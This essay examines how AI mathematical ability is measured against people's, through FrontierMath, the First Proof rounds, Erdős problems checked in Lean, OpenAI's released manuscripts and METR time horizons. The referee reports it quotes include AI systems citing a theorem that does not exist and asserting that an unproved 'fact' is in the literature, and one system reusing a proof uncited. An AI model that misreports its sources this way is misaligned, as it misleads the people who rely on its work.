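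Even when budgets are equal, the result can depend on their size, because people and machines use extra money differently. Repeated runs raised GPT-5's FrontierMath score but never solved some problems, whereas a specialist who has understood a problem after one day may solve it on the second. The machine would then score higher at $10 per problem but might score lower at $2,000. A score at one budget can't show this, so the best correction is to report scores for both sides at several budgets. Epoch AI gives AI systems a fixed budget on its Erdős problems, which at least makes their results comparable with each other.

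### Which side each difference favours

| Difference | Usually favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Either | A weak harness holds the machine back, but extra tools and attempts help it |
| Contamination and access | The machine | It may have seen problems that are new to people |
| Guessable answers | The machine | It can check many cases and doesn't have to prove the pattern |
| Faulty problems | People, while machines are ahead | Wrong keys cost the stronger side more marks |
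| Time and money | Either | Short tests and small budgets suit the machine, and long ones may suit people |

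## Research problems that have no human score

The teams at MIT could attempt 23 problems in an afternoon, but many research problems take a specialist weeks, so nobody can give them to a room full of people and count the correct answers. Test designers instead use problems that their authors have solved but not published, or open problems, which nobody has solved. Either choice fixes the human score before testing starts, so the score doesn't measure how good mathematicians are. It is 100% on the unpublished problems, because an author had to solve each one before it could go on the test, and 0% on open problems, because a solution would have disqualified the problem.

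### FrontierMath against the whole profession

More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems to FrontierMath. At its launch in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of them, and Besiroglu and colleagues described a large gap between AI and the "collective prowess" of the mathematical community.

An individual mathematician might have scored much closer to the models. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked at some of the research-level problems, found that none were really in his area, and had no idea how to solve them. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, thought that without a specialist, solving them would take a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, working with AI and algebra software.

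If 50 professors could each solve only the 2% of problems from their own narrow field, a model that scored 2% would match each professor's score but be 98 points below their combined score. Real mathematicians know more than one narrow field, but the teams at MIT averaged only 19%.

The best scores rose quickly after the launch, including on Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025.

| Date | Problems | Best score |
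|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First edition, without Tier 4 | Under 2% |
| July 2025 | Tier 4, original edition | About 5% |
| May 2026 | Tier 4, original edition | 48% |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, corrected edition | 97.6% |

QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the scores for July 2025 and September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the latest score, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Astra then solved the only problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores have risen since May partly because of the new edition, on which the system that had scored 48% also did much better.

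One model can therefore answer nearly all the Tier 4 problems, which a group of mathematicians wrote and solved between them. Nobody knows what a single mathematician would score. Extending the trend to 100% would have predicted when the test would stop being useful, not when AI would match a mathematician.

### Ten unpublished proofs

The First Proof project, unlike FrontierMath, asks for proofs. In its informal first round, in February 2026, the organisers published ten problems, let anyone try them for a week, and did not grade the results. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI believed at least five of its solutions were probably correct, then raised the number to six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one. In the organisers' own trials, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two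 were correct.

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. According to Abouzaid and Srivastava, each problem's author needed a complete proof of at most eight pages that had never been public, and had to write down in advance how novel and how difficult it was. The authors also gave their problems to several leading models for up to 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten problems that went into the test. The organisers discarded two other candidates at this stage, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because a model found a paper in a search from which the answer followed quickly.

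Most of the problems take years of background to read, but Problem 3 is an exception. Several coins are tossed, and each lands heads with probability p. Each coin has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For which values of p is the total weight of the heads at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are?

Take p = 0.4 and three coins of equal weight. One head weighs only a third, so at least two coins must land heads, which happens with probability

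3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

That is less than 0.4, so 0.4 is not one of the values. The authors suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but could prove it only for p up to 10^−46.

Four systems each had 24 hours to work on all ten problems without human help. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade 39 anonymous solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. A solution passed if the referees thought it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions, meaning that any mathematical gap was so easy to repair that nobody would need to check the repair.

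| System | Made by | Main model | Passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | A team mostly from ETH Zurich | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil might have scored 7 if errors in OpenAI's service had not stopped it from submitting anything for Problem 6, which the other two systems built on the same model solved. Momus also had technical faults, so its single pass is weak evidence about Gemini. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives ranges of six to seven for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT because some solutions were close to the pass mark.

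UCLA's harness cost about 40 times as much as a single prompt to the underlying model and passed the same number of problems. ProofCouncil passed one more than the plain model, and it solved two problems that no other system did. On Problem 5, about random processes, it used a method that was new to the referees and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result than the authors had.

### What made a problem hard for the machines

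The authors' notes let us compare human difficulty with the results.

| Problem | Field | Difficulty, according to the authors | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Several days | 3 |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Quick for someone who knows the author's earlier proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Hard to judge | 1 |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of the author's working time | 0 |
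| 5 | Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6 | Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 |
| 8 | Matroid theory | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Fairly short once one knows the trick | 3 |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

The easiest problem for people was also the easiest for machines, but the two difficulty rankings otherwise have little in common. Problem 6 took its two authors months of serious effort, but two of the three systems that submitted a solution wrote an essentially flawless one. Problem 4 took its author, Larry Guth, perhaps 30 hours, but no system got close to a proof.

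Similarity to published work seems to explain more. Richard Schwartz had adapted Problem 2 from his own proof of a famous conjecture about paper Möbius bands, changing the setting so that citing the old theorem would not be enough. All three systems that solved it translated his argument into the new setting, and two never cited his paper. ProofCouncil reused his labels and in places followed his proof line by line, which a journal would have treated as plagiarism.

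Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, said that the three unsolved problems tended to be further from the existing literature, but that it was unclear whether they were harder (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, said that the systems failed on some problems because they lacked one unexpected idea that closes the last gap in the human proof, and on others because they had a suitable plan but could not work out all the details.

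The referees' reports contain examples of both failures:

- On Problem 4, ProofCouncil found some of Guth's ideas but missed the most novel one, and admitted that its proof was incomplete. ChatGPT cited a theorem from one of Guth's own papers that would have settled the problem at once. The paper contains no such theorem.
- On Problem 8, ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" that it wrongly claimed was in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove.
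- On Problem 10, ProofCouncil and ChatGPT both had workable strategies but did not establish the central technical steps. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to put ProofCouncil's version right.

Some of these failed attempts came closer to a proof than others, which a score of zero doesn't show. ProofCouncil's attempt at Problem 10 would have saved a mathematician some work, whereas ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 4 would only have wasted their time.

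### Who got ten out of ten?

Castelvecchi reported that the systems fell short of top mathematicians, but no person took the test. The comparison implies that humans scored ten out of ten, which is true only in the sense that authors had supplied proofs for all the problems.

The problem authors' perfect score is pooled, with each author answering only the question they contributed. No author has taken the whole test under the AI systems' conditions, with 24 hours and no colleagues. If each had done so and solved their own problem and one other, they would each have scored 20%, and three of the four systems would have beaten them all. Two problems each may be too low or too high an estimate.

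The choice of problems could just as easily favour the machine. Suppose the organisers waited until ProofCouncil had proved ten new theorems, kept the proofs secret, and asked ten mathematicians to prove the same theorems. ProofCouncil would automatically score ten out of ten, and any mathematician who proved six would appear less able.

The preliminary trials also removed problems that models found easy, with no similar screening for people. This makes the machines' scores too low as estimates of the share of all such research problems that AI can solve. The human "ten out of ten" includes a partial answer, because the people who posed Problem 3 settled only part of it. ProofCouncil settled a different part by proving the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another infinite family of values.

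The June scores are also weak evidence of what the best AI of the time could do. The organisers accepted only systems that used publicly available models and, according to Harvard FAS, turned down offers to test the most advanced internal ones. This was sensible for a test meant to inform mathematicians about tools they can use, but it means the headline comparison was between the pooled knowledge of specialists and the products on sale in May 2026.

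### The October round

Four months later, in October, First Proof (2026) reported that for each of ten new problems, at least one of five AI systems had found a solution. The systems' pooled score was therefore also ten out of ten, so by the reasoning in the headline, they had caught up.

This time referees gave each solution a correctness score from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as correct. A system could avoid a negative score by submitting nothing. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the results for all five systems, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) names the models the systems used.

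| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| OpenAI's entry | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Anthropic's Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege answered only five problems and got three right, while Humanize, the first entrant with an openly downloadable model, made major errors in everything it submitted. Mathematicians care about this difference because they have to read whatever a system submits.

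ProofCouncil's improvement from six successes to nine could be due to chance. If the 20 problems were split at random into two batches of ten, the second batch would contain nine or more of its 15 successes about 15% of the time. The new problems may also have been easier or harder for AI. The fall in cost is clearer. OpenAI's entry passed five problems for $117 in June and seven for $36 in October.

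The organisers plan the next round for January 2027. A human score would require giving the problems to mathematicians who did not write them, and the organisers have not said they will do this.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Nobody has solved an open problem, so test designers who use one don't automatically score 100% on it, and a model can't have memorised a complete solution. But open problems also have no answer key, so the designers need another way to recognise a correct answer.

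One way is to ask for an object that is hard to find and easy to check. Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of four other positive fifth powers. Finding a counterexample took almost two centuries, but a computer can confirm in an instant that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

In January 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Open Problems, a collection of problems that had resisted serious attempts by professional mathematicians and whose solutions were meant to be checked by a program. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, which such a program can't check. They also note that the object a problem asks for may not exist. If Euler had been right, for example, a model asked for a counterexample to his conjecture would have had none to find. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the collection's 50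 problems are unsolvable for this reason, which would put the highest possible score between 60% and 90%. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions.

FrontierMath Erdős avoids these difficulties by requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. One of its questions is how many colours we need to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the test has a separate statement for each number, and a model can prove or disprove any of them.

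Thomas Bloom chose the 68 statements from the 652 Erdős problems that were still open. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and each solution had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the four other models solved none.

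Astra scored 3% on these 68 problems, far below its 97.6% on Tier 4. Mathematicians have given most of the problems a great deal of attention in recent decades, and a mathematician who had 72 hours for each would very likely solve none of them. Under those conditions, Astra would probably outrank almost everyone.

The score may also understate what AI can do. A model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, especially if it first has to rebuild standard results that Lean's library doesn't contain. The list also includes only problems that were open in August 2026, so it leaves out every Erdős problem that AI had already solved, including the unit distance conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom call the solutions to that conjecture and two other well-known problems a watershed.

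### Successes without a denominator

Most news about AI and open problems doesn't come from tests with a fixed list of problems. Tao has complained that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, so we don't know how many problems the AI tried. They often don't disclose the cost or how much human experts helped.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten major open problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computation. He also quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, who said that they had tried other major problems without success. Brown did not say how many, so the success rate can't be calculated from his statement.

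OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts by The Next Web's count, all written by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the manuscripts cover 372 of about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had posed to the model. OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Even if every claim is right, the model fully solved only about 6% of the problems it tried.

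Nobody has yet checked all of these claims. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics. About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, but Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file. If someone miswrote Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number greater than 4 and less than 4 is the sum of two primes", Lean would accept a proof because no such numbers exist, even though the actual conjecture remains open. As of 10 October, no one had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

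A random sample gives a very different success rate. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, at most one per paper. They gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave those it couldn't resolve to a stronger version, and the remainder to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models claimed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A second copy of the model that produced each solution then reviewed it, and 84% of the solutions passed.

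| Problems | How they were chosen | Tried | Fully solved | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conjectures | At random | 200 | About 105 (53%) | AI review |
| OpenAI's October list | Major open problems | About 4,000 | About 234 (6%) | Lean for some, experts for few |
| FrontierMath Erdős | The most interesting and difficult of 652 | 68 | 2 (3%) | Lean |

The three rows come from different models and budgets, but the choice of problems probably accounts for most of the difference. Many of the random conjectures had been public for only a few months, and some didn't say what their authors meant to ask. One of the model's counterexamples was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. About 60% of the counterexamples from the first two rounds that passed review were objects a specialist would have on a standard list of things to try. The median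 cost of a first attempt was under a dollar.

A conjecture's author would be grateful for these results, but they don't show that the model is a better mathematician than the author. The author may have spent only ten minutes on the conjecture before including it as a remark at the end of a paper.

### How many people had tried?

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of ability the more people have tried it and failed. Suppose each expert who seriously attempts a problem has a 2% chance of solving it. The probability that the problem is still open is 0.98³, or 94%, after three attempts, and 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 2%, after 200. So a problem that is still open after three attempts may not be especially hard, but if it is still open after 200, each expert's chance of solving it is almost certainly below 2%.

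Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, says that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular. The solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. An AI that solves such a problem has outperformed few people, and possibly none who tried seriously.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, is at the other extreme. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had developed with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified a day later that the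 statement and the proof were correct. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that a mathematician at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

Alpöge and Claude's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is stronger evidence than any earlier result that AI can help to do what generations of mathematicians could not. It is harder to tell whether it shows the AI's level of ability or the mathematician's. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One of its techniques doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He also says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he is not yet an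 expert in the parts it contributed. Claude might never have taken this approach on its own, and Alpöge would probably not have finished without Claude's help.

Other mathematicians are still working to understand the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. The Fields medallist James Maynard said nobody yet fully understood the argument.

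Solving a famous problem is evidence that an AI, with or without help, outperformed everyone who had tried that problem. But an AI's abilities can be uneven, so ranking it above mathematicians in general requires evidence about the rest of their work, such as explaining proofs, judging which questions to ask next, and supervising students.

The scale of OpenAI's October release is at least some evidence of breadth. Leech and colleagues report an average of three hours of computation per result. If failed attempts took as long, the whole list of 4,000 problems took 12,000 hours, or about six working years for one person. No mathematician could solve even a tenth of 234 major open problems, across most areas of mathematics, in that time. If most of the claims turn out to be correct, the model can solve far more open problems in a given time than any individual, despite failing on 94% of those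 it tried.

### Superhuman and jagged

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thinks models are already superhuman at some mathematical tasks. In a podcast that Epoch AI published in January 2026, he also argued that their abilities could stay uneven for a long time.

There is little reason to doubt the first claim. Howlett reports that the systems in First Proof's June round were particularly good at finding obscure references and persistently trying standard techniques. On one problem, a system carried out a strategy that the authors had considered but found too tedious to pursue. These strengths were enough for a model to prove several theorems that had taken specialists weeks. A pocket calculator is also superhuman at its task, but its speed at arithmetic doesn't bring it any closer to a proof.

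The second claim is more doubtful because some gaps have closed quickly. In June, three of First Proof's ten problems went unsolved by every system, and in October none did. Scores on Tier 4 rose from about 5% to saturation in 14 months. A claim made in January that AI could not solve a certain type of problem had a good chance of being wrong by the autumn.

Litt can answer that new weaknesses become visible as the old ones disappear. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten October problems, but a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. In the experiment by Jenne and colleagues, the models wrote many lemmas but introduced very few definitions of their own, although a good definition is often a mathematician's most useful contribution.

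Abouzaid and Srivastava consider finding interesting conjectures and the right concepts at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do this. If AI remains weak at it, none of the scores above would reveal the weakness or show when it disappeared.

A model's profile can also be jagged without falling below the human level. Suppose mathematicians score 50 on each of ten skills and a model scores between 60 and 200. Its profile is extremely uneven, but it is better at every skill. So even if Litt is right that jaggedness will last, mathematicians may not keep an advantage in any skill. In late 2026 they still seem to be better at choosing questions and explaining answers. How long that lasts depends on skills that no one has measured.

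### Counting acknowledgements

Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. This share measures use, not mathematical ability. It can include an author who asked a model to find a reference or tidy up some English as well as one whose main lemma came from a model. The share can also rise because authors have become more willing to admit using AI, which probably explains some of the sixfold increase. It could later fall as AI becomes too ordinary to mention, just as few papers thank a search engine.

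The 6% that credited AI with a substantial research contribution is closer to a measure of ability, but we still can't use it to rank a model against people. A substantial contribution may be something the author could have done in a week, or something nobody in the field could have done. To tell these apart, we would need to know how long the same work would have taken a person.

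## Human working time as the common unit

Human working time can serve as a common unit for results as different as exam questions and research theorems. Mathematicians already use it informally. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* uses the same unit to define a "vastly superhuman" mathematical AI as one that can, within a couple of hours or so, formally prove or disprove anything that a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years.

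METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

### From success rates to minutes

For most of its software tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR then runs a model on every task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

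log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. When t equals h, p is 50% and the log-odds are zero. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, about the average on METR's software tasks. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and

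p = 1/(1 + e^1.2) ≈ 23%.

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

The chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so this model sometimes completes tasks much longer than its horizon and often fails much shorter ones. Its chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks that take people 12 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found the same ratio in practice, with 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

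The shape of the curve is an assumption. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if a long task is a chain of steps, and the model has the same small chance of failing at each, its chance of success should fall exponentially with the task's length. A task four times as long as the horizon would then have a success rate of 0.5⁴, or about 6%, instead of 23%.

The formula doesn't include the time the AI takes. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By that rule, the horizon implied by the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 depends on how long a person would have needed for each one, not for all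 of them together.

### Putting mathematics on the clock

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks. Two were in mathematics, and METR had to estimate the human times for both.

The first was Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. METR had no timed contestants, so it started from the exam's limit of 180 minutes for 15 questions and assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. If the times grow by the same factor from each question to the next, the first takes about 4.8 minutes and the last about 23.8. METR then divided by the estimated chance that a contestant who scores about 10 out of 15 would solve the question. This chance ranged from 0.98 for the first question to 0.10 for the last, so the adjusted times are roughly

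4.8/0.98 ≈ 4.9 minutes and 23.8/0.10 = 238 minutes.

For the MATH benchmark, Thomas Kwa timed himself. He had taken the AIME four times at school, so he was much better at such problems than most people. He worked without a calculator until he had four examples at each of the five difficulty levels. He got 24 out of 28 questions right and adjusted the time for each level by his success rate at that level.

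The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more across mathematics contests, science questions and programming. On Mock AIME, the horizon doubled about every three months, a 16-fold increase per year. Horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, while the horizon of Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double.

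### Where the four hours come from

The figure of 238 minutes for the last AIME question is the expected total time if contestants try it one after another, for 23.8 minutes each, until one solves it. This takes ten people on average. The total can exceed the exam's 180 minutes because it adds up the time of several people.

Ten people working for 24 minutes each are not equivalent to one person working for four hours. If a question depends on a trick that only one contestant in ten knows, the other nine might not find it in a whole day. If it only needs a long calculation, most of them might finish in 40 minutes. The adjustment also fits poorly with METR's idea of a long task. METR doesn't count 1,000 short problems as one long task, because many people could work on them in parallel, but the ten contestants could work in parallel too.

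The adjustment makes a large difference to the measured rate of progress. Before it, the last question takes five times as long as the first, or 2.3 doublings. Afterwards, it takes 49 times as long, or 5.6 doublings. If the models' horizon took 17 months to climb from the first question to the last, the same model answers would give a doubling time of about three months with the adjusted times and more than seven with the unadjusted ones.

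METR had a good reason to adjust task lengths for human failures. Without the adjustment, a question that nine out of ten good contestants fail would count as only five times as hard as one that nearly all of them solve. But the three-month figure mostly reflects how METR chose to convert those failures into minutes, and METR warned that its trends are fairly sensitive to the estimated task lengths.

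The adjusted time also depends on the choice of contestant. For someone with an 80% chance of solving the last question, it would be about 30 minutes instead of four hours. METR noted that top scorers would produce shorter times, and chose a weaker contestant to match the people used for its other benchmarks.

### Horizons longer than any question

A model can get a horizon of several hours without attempting a problem that takes a person ten minutes. For some benchmarks, including MATH, METR did not have results for individual questions, so it assumed a slope of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce each model's overall score. The table shows what this method gives for an invented test on which every question takes a person five minutes.

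| Score | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 63 minutes |
| 96% | 3.3 hours |
| 98% | 7.5 hours |
| 99% | 17 hours |
| 100% | Infinite |

Raising the model's score from 98% to 99% raises its measured horizon from 7.5 hours to 17. On a 500-question test, that is five more correct answers. Errors in the answer key also limit the measured horizon. If 2% of the accepted answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores only 98%, so its measured horizon can't exceed 7.5 hours.

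The result also depends heavily on the assumed slope. A score of 96% gives a horizon of 3.3 hours with a slope of 0.6, but only 31 minutes with a slope of 1.2. METR could check the assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, where it had separate results for each difficulty level. The slope there was much steeper than 0.6, so the approximate method greatly overestimated the horizon of o4-mini, one of the best models.

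METR acknowledged that many of its horizons were extrapolations beyond the range of question lengths on the test. It calculated doubling times using only the period when the trend was within that range, so the growth rates are less vulnerable to extrapolation error than the longest horizons.

Careless mistakes on easy tasks can make a model's horizon longer. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it fell to 50% at a longer task length. This matters for mathematics because models' abilities are uneven. A model that solves some hard problems but slips up on easy ones can get a longer horizon than one that solves the same hard problems and all the easy ones.

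### Is a longer problem harder for a machine?

A time horizon only makes sense if problems that take people longer are also harder for models. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if most models had a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Mock AIME passed this check, and its slope was similar for weak and strong models. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models did hardly any worse on the longer ones.

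The Mock AIME result is weaker evidence than it seems because the "times" come from each question's position in the exam and from estimated human failure rates. It shows that models tend to fail the questions that people fail, but measured times would be needed to tell whether models also tend to fail the questions that take people longest. For MATH, METR would have needed the models' results on individual questions, which it put on its list of future experiments along with FrontierMath.

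Research problems give some reason to doubt that human working time predicts AI success. In First Proof's June round, AI systems solved the problem that had taken people months but not the one that had taken about 30 hours. If the first took four months of full-time work, it is about 4.5 doublings longer, so with a slope of 0.6 the odds of solving it should have been about 15 times lower. The prediction failed badly here, although two problems can't refute a statistical relationship.

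Two problems can also take a person equally long for different reasons. A calculation may have 60 steps, and a model can go wrong at any of them. The problem about Jumpy the grasshopper has a short solution, and a pupil who spends an hour on it probably spends most of that hour looking for one idea. It isn't obvious why an hour of searching and an hour of calculating should be equally hard for a model.

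Even for software, doubling the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that it does. Difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

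*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) had found that a straight line fits the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time well on an earlier version of the same task collection (R² = 0.81). The two findings are compatible because, when tasks range from seconds to many hours, a line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch in the middle. But the AIME's unadjusted times, from about 5 to 24 minutes, lie entirely inside the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found for software. If mathematics has a similar flat stretch, a rapidly growing horizon on such questions may reflect only a modest gain in ability.

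Liu and colleagues also criticise METR's cross-domain study for relying on rules of thumb specific to each benchmark. They instead estimate a task's difficulty from which models solve it, then convert that difficulty into human time, which avoids timing people on every new test. However, the conversion rate comes from METR's software tasks. Applying it to mathematics would assume, rather than test, that mathematics tasks are as hard for models as programming tasks that take people the same time.

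### Whose hour?

The same task can take one person much longer than another. Kwa and colleagues report that when METR had people fix issues in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model's 60-minute horizon in contractor time would be 3 to 12 minutes in maintainer time.

The differences in mathematics can be far larger. The First Proof problem, for example, was quick only for someone who knew Richard Schwartz's earlier proof. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt says that some mathematicians who are much better than him overall probably couldn't prove some of his theorems as quickly, because they approach problems differently.

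If students always took ten times as long as specialists, measuring in student hours would make every horizon ten times longer without changing the doubling time. But this ratio probably grows with the difficulty of the problem, because harder problems require more background.

Suppose one problem takes a specialist 1 hour and a student 2 hours, while another takes the specialist 10 hours and the student 200, most of them spent learning the field. If a model's horizon moves from the first problem to the second within a year, it has doubled 3.3 times in specialist time but 6.6 times in student time, so the same progress looks twice as fast when measured with students.

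A forecast that runs from school contests to research is especially likely to mix the working times of different kinds of people. Willison (2025) quotes Litt's warning after the first olympiad gold medals that contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on a problem, whereas good research takes months or years. Going from 1.5 hours to six months of full-time work is a little over nine doublings, but the first figure is for a teenager and the second is for a specialist. The teenager might need years to solve the research problem, and the specialist might need all afternoon for the olympiad problem. To count doublings properly, a forecaster has to choose one kind of person and estimate how long that person would take on both kinds of problem.

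### METR's case for keeping the measure

METR acknowledges that the measure is imprecise. Its *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports a software horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also cautions against handing an AI every task shorter than its horizon, since some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. Very long horizons are hard to interpret because most projects that take people months require collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

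METR keeps the measure mainly because it wants to know the rate of progress, which it can estimate fairly accurately even when individual horizons are inaccurate. Its longest software tasks take humans about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13 doublings. If METR overestimates the time for the longest tasks by a factor of two, that adds one doubling and overstates the rate by about 8%. This argument is weaker for Mock AIME, where the adjusted times span only 5.6 doublings and the same mistake would change the rate by 18%.

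Nguyen and Fithian's analysis gives the trend some further support. They also estimated each AI's ability directly, without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, their results were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The trend may therefore describe growing ability quite well even where the hours are doubtful, though calling the result a time horizon would then be misleading.

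The three-month doubling time for Mock AIME is weak evidence that AI learns mathematics unusually quickly, because most of the difference from software may come from the choice of years. In January 2026, METR gave software doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Contest mathematics seems to have improved more than twice as fast as software by the first figure, but at about the same rate by the last.

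Longer tasks are now the main obstacle to measuring software progress. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that should take at least eight hours. It estimated the rest, and it thinks only 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true time, so a four-hour task could be labelled as one hour or sixteen.

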